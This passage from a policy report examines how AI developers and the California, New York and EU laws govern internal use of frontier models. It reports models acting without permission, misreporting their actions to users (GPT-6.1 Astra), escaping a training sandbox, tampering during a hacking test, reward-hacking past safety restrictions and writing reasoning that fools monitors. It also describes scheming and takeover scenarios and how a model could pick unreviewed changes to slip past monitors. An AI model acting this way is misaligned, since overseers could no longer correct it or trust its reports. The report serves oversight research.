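To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the affected period for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming conversations chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Anthropic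 considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This is fairly good evidence that contractors did not misuse the models openly and often, but weaker evidence that nobody misused them carefully. Sonnet 5 could have missed someone who asked a series of harmless-looking questions, and in the red-teaming exercises a dangerous request would have looked like part of the job. If 35 of the 378 red-teaming conversations had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would still have missed all of them about one time in 20. Red-teaming is also the job Anthropic thought an attacker could have used to get in, so these conversations deserved more attention than a small sample.

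Anthropic now rates the February risk from known weapons as "low", instead of "very low but not negligible". The higher rating is consistent with finding no misuse, because a risk rating describes what could have happened, given who had access and which safeguards were working. Anthropic had been wrong about both in February. It also concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That applies to the August ratings too, since the company can account only for the gaps it has found.

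Anthropic had already found another flaw on the same platforms. In April, after an outside tip, it confirmed that a few contractors had exploited the flaw to get an API key, a code that gives software access to the company's models. They used the key for work outside their assignments. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not take any model weights or reach customer data.

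That same month, Anthropic had left external pathways out of its analysis of Mythos Preview because so few outsiders had access to the model. A few extra users hardly change that argument, and it was about misaligned models, not misuse. But the official customer list left out some outsiders who could use Mythos Preview.

The contractor case exposes a weakness in company-wide reports but also supports their use. Anthropic's February report had the widest scope of any it had written, but it missed about 50,000 people because the company had labelled their traffic as its own. But the policy's requirement to look back gave Anthropic a place to correct an earlier verdict in public. Anthropic would have had less reason to reopen a six-month-old rating in a system card on its latest model. Anthropic says it disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. The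 Next Web noted in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

The correction also came from Anthropic itself, with little outside checking. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying it out, approve each report, and at least 200 employees must receive the unredacted version. When the August report came out, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to demand an outside review but had not used it.

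## OpenAI and Google DeepMind: what company policy requires at each stage

Anthropic promises company-wide reports on a schedule. OpenAI promises to publish safety findings with each release, so a model that stays inside the company can go through several reviews that outsiders never see. Google DeepMind's policy requires approval for some internal uses of a model but doesn't commit the company to publishing its reasons.

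A written policy can commit a developer to assess a risk, to finish some step before a model moves to the next stage, or to tell outsiders what it found. These commitments are easy to confuse. A company could test every model for sabotage without agreeing to stop at any particular result, and it could block a dangerous model without telling anyone.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI has one set of rules based on what a model can do and another based on where people use it. The first set is in the *Preparedness Framework*, last updated to a second version in April 2025. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment for models that reach its "High" level of capability, and also during development for those that reach "Critical". The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, oversees the process but can't block a release itself. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness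 Framework*, the group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then advises senior management on whether to deploy.

The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the second version for giving prominence to misalignment during internal deployment, which the first version covered in a single sentence. But it argues that the framework is a weak commitment because OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

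The framework also has an exception for competition. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. This exception makes some sense for misuse, because an attacker who can already use the rival's model gains less from OpenAI's, but little sense for sabotage inside OpenAI, because a rival's release doesn't make that less likely.

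OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to address new laws, but still called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach. By August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, much of which dates to 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds.

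OpenAI described the second set of rules in its post of 18 November 2026. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. The table combines the rules in that post with the company's other published rules.

| Stage | Review | Main safeguards | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | An approved safety case for every job that runs agents | Sandboxes, no live internet, monitoring | Occasional posts, some of them after incidents; reports by outside assessors |
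| Internal deployment | A safety review before employees use the model for practical work | Alignment, system-level controls, live monitoring | Occasional posts; reports by outside assessors |
| External deployment | A further safety review, and the Safety Advisory Group's advice under the *Preparedness Framework* | Alignment, system-level controls, monitoring | Safety findings with each frontier release |

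OpenAI requires reviews between stages, but it says only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under that wording, a model could go from training to everyday use by employees without a review by that senior group.

The safety case for research jobs is a newer requirement. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it fits into Control Room, a system OpenAI introduced in November. Each research job gets an identity number, which the software that runs the model checks before producing any output. Once someone orders a job to stop, the model can produce output for at most 35 more seconds. If Control Room breaks down, no research job can use a model.

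OpenAI also sets a time limit for deciding whether to pause a job. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring that the company introduced after the Hugging Face breach. It applies to reinforcement learning and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a short piece of text) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests that the model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm; otherwise, they are expected to pause the job. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

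Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that during the escape of 20 September, the alert came after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. Control Room would not have prevented that delay, because its 35 seconds begin only after somebody has decided to stop.

Outsiders will depend heavily on the assessors now working at OpenAI for information about internal use. thezvi quotes Apollo Research's plan for two public reports, one on whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers and another that includes internal deployment. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it in writing or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

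### When Google DeepMind reviews internal use

Google DeepMind extended its rules to internal use in steps. In February 2025, it required a governance body to approve a safety case before it made a model with critical capabilities generally available (Google DeepMind, 2025). By September, it had extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments, having decided that they could also be dangerous if a model was advanced enough at AI research (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current version, 3.1, came out in April 2026 and refers to "high-risk" internal deployments. This test leaves more to the company's judgement, but it is better than size, because a dozen agents with access to training code could do more damage than thousands that summarise emails.

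Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties the company's duties to two kinds of threshold. A Critical Capability Level is the point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. A Tracked Capability Level is lower and is meant to cover harm that is significant but less than severe. Some levels concern misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and others concern AI research and misalignment.

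| Level the model has reached | Before a high-risk internal deployment | Before an external deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked or critical level for misuse | Adequate security for the weights | Adequate security, and approval of the remaining risk |
| Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness | Adequate security, and approval of the remaining risk | The same |
| Critical level for AI research | Adequate security, and approval of the remaining risk, supported by a safety case | The same |

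When a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google DeepMind also requires a safety case before external deployment. A model reaches the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness when it can understand its surroundings and evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google DeepMind then periodically reassesses the risk from misalignment, including from high-risk internal use.

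The first row shows that a model that could help with a biological weapon needs no review of its misuse safeguards while only employees use it. Google DeepMind has considered misuse by insiders and decided that ordinary controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, are enough for now. That may be right for its employees, but Anthropic's experience with contractors shows that this judgement also depends on knowing who counts as an insider.

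The main weakness in the rules for internal use is that they apply only after the company finds that a model has reached one of the levels. The full assessment that would normally reveal this is due before a new model's first external deployment, so there is no fixed deadline for assessing a model that will never leave the company. Google DeepMind also checks versions of its models during development, using lighter tests and its own experience of how much they speed up research, but only "as appropriate".

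A model reaches the lower of the two critical levels for AI research when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. The company would therefore have to be using the model internally before anyone could say that it had reached the level. The review would then come after much of the internal use it was supposed to precede, unless the company had already classed the model as stealthy or its staff acted on early warning tests.

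Google DeepMind may skip the full assessment for a small release, such as one to a few trusted testers, provided that the responsible body would accept the risk even if the model had reached one of the levels. This requires more than Anthropic's one sentence on limited access to Mythos Preview, because the body must assume the model is that capable, though the public may never see its decision.

Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind considers what competitors have released. If another public model has similar abilities and weaker protections, the company may conclude that its own release adds little risk of misuse. It leaves this factor out when it assesses safeguards for AI research and misalignment, where a competitor's release wouldn't justify weaker safeguards. But it does consider competitors when it assesses security, and matching the protection they give to similar models can count as adequate.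 If every developer followed that rule, they could all end up with the same weak protection against theft.

Google DeepMind's promises about disclosure are much narrower than its promises about review. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aims to tell the appropriate government authorities. It may also consider informing other organisations. Neither provision entitles the public to read the review of an internal deployment, and the provision on telling governments wouldn't apply if the review found the risk acceptable. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the new version an improvement but calls its governance section thin and says the company still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

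### What the public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, as part of ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved it. Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from that report and from remarks by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what work it had done. In some tests it carried on with a project without asking permission, relied on external tools when that was unsafe, or gave an inaccurate account of its actions. It had also become less "lazy", OpenAI's word for giving up when a task gets difficult. Mint reports that OpenAI had to weigh this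 persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

So the public knows that OpenAI assessed the model and broadly what it found, but not how bad the results were. Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the Journal did not identify, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. A rise in deception from 1% of attempts to 2% would fit that description, as would a rise to 30%. An outsider can't tell from these accounts whether OpenAI was being very careful or had little choice.

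It is also unclear which rule stopped the release. The levels in the *Preparedness Framework* measure what a model can do, and Jain's complaints were about how it behaved. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra after finding it Critical for cybersecurity, so reaching that level doesn't by itself keep a model from the public. OpenAI seems to have based the decision on a separate standard for alignment. It deserves some credit for holding back a product when the capability levels alone gave it no reason to. But outsiders would need to know the alignment standard to check whether the next model meets it.

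OpenAI's promise to publish safety findings applies to frontier releases, so it did not cover the model the company shelved. OpenAI was still free to publish its findings. Anthropic had issued a system card for Mythos Preview, which was available to selected customers but not to the public.

Jain told the Journal that OpenAI's bar is particularly high when it releases a model to users. This implies a lower bar for employees, which could be reasonable if the company monitors them and their agents more closely. But a model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did is at least as much of a problem in a research lab as in a customer's office. To judge whether a lower bar was reasonable, an outsider would need to know whether employees kept using GPT-6.1 Astra, with what permissions, and what the review before internal deployment concluded.

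OpenAI did say that GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model that had escaped from its training sandbox eight days before the Journal's report. By 20 November, it was writing about a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that simulated attackers recovered hidden reasoning from GPT-6 Astra in 54.0% of attempts and from GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.2%. The comparison omits GPT-6.1, and it measures protection against outsiders, so it doesn't show whether the newer model stays within its instructions.

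### The dispute over internal-only models

On 24 November, Axios reported that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, they described unreleased models that were well ahead of the public ones and were difficult, at times impossible, to control in tests.

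The sources gave two main reasons. Stronger models get better at reward hacking during reinforcement learning, including by bypassing safety restrictions. Some of the most advanced models also omit parts of their reasoning or write explanations that satisfy a human monitor but don't reflect what they did, which would make reward hacking harder to catch.

Some employees thought that researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted to stop training new models, Daily Sabah reports. One proposal was to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Another, mentioned by Business Today, was to offer them only through enterprise, scientific and mathematical applications. Some employees feared that executives would put profits first. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports that neither company had formally decided to stop developing or releasing new models.

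OpenAI replied to the proposal by saying it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic responded more directly. Its spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. According to unwire.hk, Anthropic also said that it had a responsibility to monitor training and internal use, and that it had delayed the first phase of training for a recent model to strengthen security.

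The sources are anonymous, and the accounts leave out how often the models misbehaved and in which tests. But the description is consistent with what the companies have published. OpenAI has publicly reported that GPT-6.1 Astra gave inaccurate reports of its own actions, and Anthropic had already held back its stronger Model 2 from release. The report adds evidence that the doubts are widespread among people who work with these models, though two dozen sources can't show what most employees think.

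### What withholding a model changes

Withholding a model removes the pathways that require outside access, such as weapons misuse by customers and sabotage at rival developers. It also prevents adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on answers collected from the original without permission. OpenAI warns that the competitor's model may learn the original's skills without its safeguards.

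The pathways that begin inside the company remain, from corrupted research to rogue deployments. A thief could still take the weights, and might want them more if the model couldn't be used any other way. Outsiders also remain exposed to tests, as Hugging Face was.

Withholding a model can increase the internal risk. A company that can't sell an expensive model may try to recover the cost by using it more heavily in its own research, with wider permissions. In the earlier invented example, withholding the model would cut the total risk from 0.16% to 0.1%. But if the wider permissions raised the chance that sabotage succeeds inside the company from 10% to 16%, the internal risk alone would be 0.16%, and withholding the model would no longer reduce the total.

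The company would also lose the evidence that public use provides, which METR cited for Opus 4.6. Employees can supply some of it, but there are far fewer of them, and they use the model for a narrower range of work.

A company may release a model's work without releasing the model. Axios reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, and that an unreleased OpenAI model had helped to prove hundreds of other results. Other mathematicians can check a proof line by line, but they couldn't do that for training data an internal model had edited for a public model, or for code it had written for a product with millions of users. A misaligned model could affect customers through either the data or the code, even while its developer truthfully described it as internal.

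Offering a model only for enterprise, scientific and mathematical work would remove a different set of risks. This limited release would make it harder for anonymous attackers to get access, but it could leave much of the danger from misalignment in place, because businesses are the customers most likely to connect an agent to important software. OpenAI's promise to publish its safety findings would presumably apply, since this would still be a release. The promise would never cover the strongest models if they stayed inside the company permanently.

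## California, New York and the European Union: legal duties to report on internal use

When a company uses its strongest models only internally, outsiders depend on what it volunteers or what the law requires it to disclose. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research wrote that nobody seemed to be governing internal deployment. Five months later, California passed a law that requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. The European Union also has rules for the most capable models, but it is unclear how far they apply to models used only inside the company that developed them.

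### Apollo Research's warning

Stix and colleagues expected companies to have less and less reason to release their best models. Researchers are the scarcest and most valuable staff in an AI company, so a model that could do their work might be worth more inside the company than on sale. A company in the lead would also gain by keeping the model from its rivals, and perhaps by hiding its existence from them.

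In the first of their two scenarios, a company loses control of a model that is secretly scheming against it. Unaware of the scheming, the company uses the model to automate its research, possibly including its safety research. This work requires computing power and access to code, which the model uses to gain more of both without anyone noticing.

In the second scenario, automated research speeds up so much inside one company that the company gains enormous power before anyone outside can see or restrain it. This could happen even if its models are obedient. Stix and colleagues thought it could disrupt democratic institutions, either gradually or abruptly. They deliberately left out many other dangers, such as theft by a foreign state.

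They then examined more than 20 laws and proposed laws in the United States and the European Union to see whether any might already apply to internal use. Much depended on the word "deploy". They found that in most cases it could mean more than a public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly included a company's own use. They also looked at how other industries handle dangerous things not yet on sale, particularly germs and toxins, new chemicals and new pesticides. Those industries' rules commonly require organisations to evaluate risks, limit who inside the organisation has access, and share safety information with selected bodies.

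Stix and colleagues addressed their five proposals to companies. They proposed that a company should test a model for scheming before using it internally, decide who may use it and for what, and set up a board and a technical team to supervise internal deployment. The company should also give selected employees and government agencies a system card before internal use begins, and draw up emergency plans with governments. In return, governments might offer energy supplies and better security.

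### California: a public framework and a confidential summary

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines deploying a model as making it available "to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". This is narrower than the reading of "deploy" that Stix and colleagues had found possible elsewhere. A limited release to one customer counts as deployment, but internal use does not, and the law has separate rules for it.

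Those rules apply to "large frontier developers". A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It is large if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The revenue test could exempt a company that trains a huge model and uses it internally for years with nothing to sell, which is the kind of company that worried Stix and colleagues most. They mention Safe Superintelligence, which plans to have only one product, a safe superintelligence.

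A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company reviews the risks before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally", and how it protects the weights of unreleased models. It must also cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight.

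When the company deploys a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its models. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and tells the office about. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them.

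California adopted part of what Stix and colleagues proposed, since a government agency now receives some information about internal use. But they wanted agencies to have a system card before that use began, and a quarterly summary may arrive months after it starts.

The law also lets each company decide how thorough its assessments should be. According to an analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly, it sets no particular standards for what developers disclose and only requires them to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks. A company can therefore send summaries of shallow assessments. Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a statement made reasonably and in good faith is exempt even if it is wrong.

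### What counts as a catastrophe, and as internal use

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

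This definition covers a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", so harm can count even if the company never releases the model. But the second Apollo scenario falls largely outside it, because a company could gain a dangerous amount of power without any such incident. Corrupted safety research, one of the main dangers in Anthropic's sabotage reports, would count only if it contributed to a later incident that the definition covers, and a company might reasonably disagree with the state about how foreseeable that was.

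SB 53 defines "deploy" but not "internal use", so some of the earlier cases are hard to classify. Letting outsiders use a model mainly to develop or evaluate it is not deployment. The 50,000 contractors who could chat with Claude without its weapons filters were helping to develop it, so Anthropic had probably not deployed the model to them. But it would be odd to call conversations with so many people outside the company internal use. OpenAI's hacking test in July 2026 is also hard to classify, because it was not practical work for the company. The state could sensibly treat both cases as internal use, but the law's definitions don't settle whether they are.

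California also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This category is narrow. The breach of Hugging Face hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it could qualify only under the provision on models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether the agents did this, because METR and OpenAI give different accounts of their tampering. The provision also excludes deception during a test designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, so the exclusion may not apply, though this is debatable.

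Employees may also give the state information. The California Legislature prohibited developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The protection covers reports to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, and people within the company who have authority over the employee or can investigate the problem. Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research are not on that list. This part of the law might therefore not have protected the employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October, two of whom blamed their dismissal on their contact with outside evaluators.

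### New York: nearly the same text, but more say for the regulator

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had agreed on substantial changes with the legislature and signed them on 27 March 2026. Another law firm's analysis, Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), notes that the changes added, among other things, the duty to send summaries on internal use.

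The New York State Senate's revised text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines deployment, catastrophic risk and large frontier developer as California does, so it has the same gaps around contractors, tests and companies without revenue. Maheshwari and colleagues call the two laws substantially identical, which is fair for most of what a company must assess, but New York gives its regulator more influence.

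New York's regulator is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Companies must send it their summaries every three months unless it agrees to another schedule, whereas in California they only have to notify the state of a different schedule. The office can make rules and may consider requiring further reports or publications, so it could specify what a summary must contain. It may also pass summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to New York's Attorney General. Companies have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

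The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, a first penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue. That may not stop a company determined to keep something secret, though losing the state's trust could hurt it more than the penalty.

New York's law applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, a limit that matters most for models that stay inside the company. If a company trained and ran an unreleased model entirely in California, and only its staff there used it, the law wouldn't apply. If one engineer in a Manhattan office used the model over the company's network, the state could argue that it was operating partly in New York, but the law doesn't make clear whether the user's location or the computer's counts.

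### Europe: clear for models on sale, disputed for the rest

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which AI companies helped to write, sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

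Maheshwari and colleagues find the European position on internal use less clear than the American one. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the risks from developing and using general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. The article doesn't specify whether this includes a company's use of its own model.

The Code is more explicit, defining "use" as use by the signatory or by others. Signatories must assess the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk. They must protect their models against insiders, and against models that try to copy themselves elsewhere or commit sabotage. Their reports to the European AI Office must describe how they have used a model and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They must also explain in detail why they consider the remaining risk acceptable.

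These provisions make it hard for a signatory to ignore its internal use of a model that it also sells in Europe, but they may not cover a model it never sells. The Code requires a signatory to write its report before it puts a model on the European market, so a company could argue that an unreleased model never triggers the duty. The opposing argument is that the Act covers risks from development, which happens before any sale, and that the Code would have little reason to define use to include the signatory's own if the duty concerned only customers. Both readings are plausible. A company following the narrow one could report on the model it sells and say little about an unreleased model that wrote the training code for it.

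The Code also requires signatories to make someone responsible for checking whether the company handles systemic risk adequately and for reporting the results to the board or a similar body (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*). The board could then learn about internal use even if no regulator received a report on it.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and Code) |
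|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of deployment | Making a model available to a third party, except mainly for development or evaluation | The same | The Code relies on "use", by the signatory or others |
| Assessment for internal use | Catastrophic risk, including models that get round oversight, by the company's own method | The same, with the method described "in detail" | Systemic risk, including automated AI research and insider threats |
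| Assessment for outside access | Catastrophic risk, by the company's own method | The same | Systemic risk |
| Who receives reports on internal use | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| How often | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company chooses | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the office accepts | Before a model goes on the market, with later updates |
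| What is public | The framework, and a transparency report for each deployed model | The same | No set list of what to publish about internal use |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 |
| A model the company never releases | Covered, if the developer is large enough | Covered, if the company develops or operates it partly in New York | Disputed |

In California and New York, a company that doesn't deploy a model still has the duties on internal use. It doesn't have to publish a transparency report, which is due only on deployment. Selling software that the model wrote, or a smaller model trained on its answers, would not count as deploying the model.

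### One report for three sets of rules

Maheshwari and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wrote their guide in April 2026 so that a company could prepare one report on internal use for all three governments. The guide is considerably more demanding than the American laws, which require only a summary of whatever assessments a company has made. Under the guide, a company would write a safety case for its internal use, include the best counterarguments, and explain why it left out any evidence the guide recommends.

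The guide defines internal use as the use of unreleased models, and of released ones when the company's own version has greater abilities, wider access or weaker filters. Stix and colleagues' definition covered only systems available exclusively inside the company. Read literally, it would have excluded Opus 4.6 once customers had it, even while Anthropic was using its own copies to edit training data.

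The guide covers two threats. The model might misbehave on its own initiative, or an employee or contractor might misuse, steal or tamper with it. Either could lead to sabotaged research, a catastrophe such as a biological attack, or an unauthorised copy of the weights. For each threat, the company would give evidence on means, motive and opportunity, three headings borrowed from METR.

| | The model misbehaves | An insider misuses, steals or alters the model |
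|---|---|---|
| Means | Skill at AI research, hacking and persuasion; ability to recognise tests and hide its reasoning | How much more the model helps with weapons than public models do; whether it refuses harmful requests from staff |
| Motive | Behaviour when it seems to be unwatched; cheating on tasks; signs of deception in its internal activity | Background checks; breaches of security rules; numbers of staff flagged as a concern |
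| Opportunity | Permissions; human review of its work; results of attempts to defeat the monitors | Numbers of people with each kind of access; records of their use; approval by a second person |

Maheshwari and colleagues expect arguments about means to fail first, because models keep improving. Arguments about opportunity are most convincing when the company regularly tests its safeguards by attacking them. They think safety will depend mainly on motive in the long run, since a capable and widely used model may have both the means and the opportunity.

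The company would update its report every three months, or within 14 days if a change undermined the safety case. A new tool or a bug fix would not normally require an update by itself. The quarterly report is meant to catch small changes that add up.

### An unreleased model that writes most of the code

Suppose a company has $2 billion in revenue and an unreleased model that writes 80% of the company's new code. The model is within the guide's scope because it is more capable than anything the company sells. The guide would require a full report because the company has no safety case for the model yet.

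The 80% figure is weaker evidence of the model's means than it seems, because it could reflect thousands of routine edits or a few difficult projects. The company should also report what share of its real programming tasks the model can complete, and how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI models compared with those designed by people. Maheshwari and colleagues admit that even the share of tasks is hard to measure, because somebody has to decide how to weight the tasks and how much human help is too much. The company should also state how much of the model's reasoning is in readable language.

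On motive, the company would describe how the model behaved when it appeared to be unmonitored, and list any troubling incidents from the model's daily work, including minor ones. The company would also have to discuss serious misbehaviour by other companies' models and explain why it didn't expect the same from its own. Since July 2026, that misbehaviour would include the attack on Hugging Face.

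For opportunity, the company would report how much of the model's code goes into its products and systems without human review, and how often its automated monitor catches sabotage. Suppose staff review 95% of the changes and never miss a planted flaw, while the monitor catches 80% of flaws in the rest. A flaw in a randomly chosen change would have a 1% chance of getting through (5% × 20%). But if the model could tell which changes people would not review, it could put the flaw in one of them and raise the chance to 20%. Neither average would show this risk, so a regulator should also ask whether the model can predict which changes people will review.

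Five weeks later, the company lets the model merge some of its own changes without asking. This gives the model more opportunity for sabotage, so a company following the guide would send an update within two weeks. On California's default schedule, the state might not hear of the change for eight weeks.

The section on insiders would go to regulators in a separate confidential annex. It would give how many employees and contractors could use the model, how many could use a version that refuses nothing, and what records the company kept of their conversations. Gathering this information might have exposed the contractors' access at Anthropic, but only if somebody had checked who was actually sending the messages that the system labelled as internal. The rest of the report would better suit a public summary, although the company should still consider whether a misbehaving model might read it.

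The guide has two weak points. The first is its safety standard, under which internal use should not add meaningfully more risk than publicly available AI and other tools already pose. This works reasonably well for an employee who wants help with a weapon, since they could ask a public model instead. But it works poorly for sabotage, because no public model has permission to edit the company's training code. Anthropic's policy on absolute risk fits that threat better.

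Second, the guide leaves out theft by outsiders unless an insider helps them, on the grounds that stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing a public one. Even if that is right, a thief could gain much more from an internal model. In an earlier report from the same institute, *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney describe unreleased systems as a prime target for theft and judge that the industry's security is probably insufficient against advanced attackers such as foreign states. A company following the guide could therefore omit one of the more serious dangers of an unreleased model from its report.

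### Is a separate report worth the trouble?

Some objections to reporting on internal use concern cost and duplication, since a company that already writes system cards, risk reports and safety frameworks would have to describe many of the same tests again. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) accept that a section in each system card would be easier to produce. But they prefer a regular standalone report, because system cards appear only when a company releases something, and research that doesn't contribute to a particular release could go unreported for a long time.

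According to the guide, most of the cost will probably come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models and decide how to report on them, but the guide does not estimate the amount. It would reduce later costs by letting a company cite recent tests instead of repeating them, and confirm its previous argument if little had changed. The inventory could be useful in itself, since a company needs to know which models are running and who can use them before it can protect them.

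A company could use one assessment of internal and external use for both its public transparency report and its confidential summary. SB 53 lets it put the transparency report inside a larger document, and the summary can draw on any assessment that covers internal use. A combined assessment would also be more likely to catch dangers that cross from one kind of use to the other.

Other objections are about security and trade secrets. A description of a company's monitors might help a thief, a disloyal employee or the model itself evade them. Figures on computing power could reveal the company's plans, and news that one developer had moved much of its computing power to automated research might push others to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing broad summaries, delaying some details and giving the rest to regulators or to evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements.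 They add that a company can usually describe safely how it trains a model to behave well, but that describing the particular filters and monitors that catch misbehavior is riskier.

Companies already disclose some of this voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, reported that its staff estimated an average fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview. But confidential reports carry a risk, because a government office that holds security details from every major developer would be an attractive target. Companies could lower that risk by reporting how well a safeguard performed in tests without explaining how to defeat it.

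The opposite complaint about confidentiality is that a secret report does little for the public. The reply is that companies may be more candid in private, and that a duty to publish everything could discourage them from looking for problems. Charnock and colleagues concede that regulators and outsiders may find it hard to verify a report, but think companies have weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. That risk may deter lies, but it does little to prevent honest mistakes, such as the one about contractors in Anthropic's February report.

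Independent checks by embedded evaluators or a company's own auditors would help more. Gomez and colleagues found that outside checks rarely covered the risks of using models before release, and they argue that internal auditors who report to the board could cover some of those risks. Auditors can judge safeguards better if they see code and monitoring systems, but each additional person with that access increases the risk of a leak. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest giving auditors different levels of access, or having them examine the most sensitive material in a secure room.

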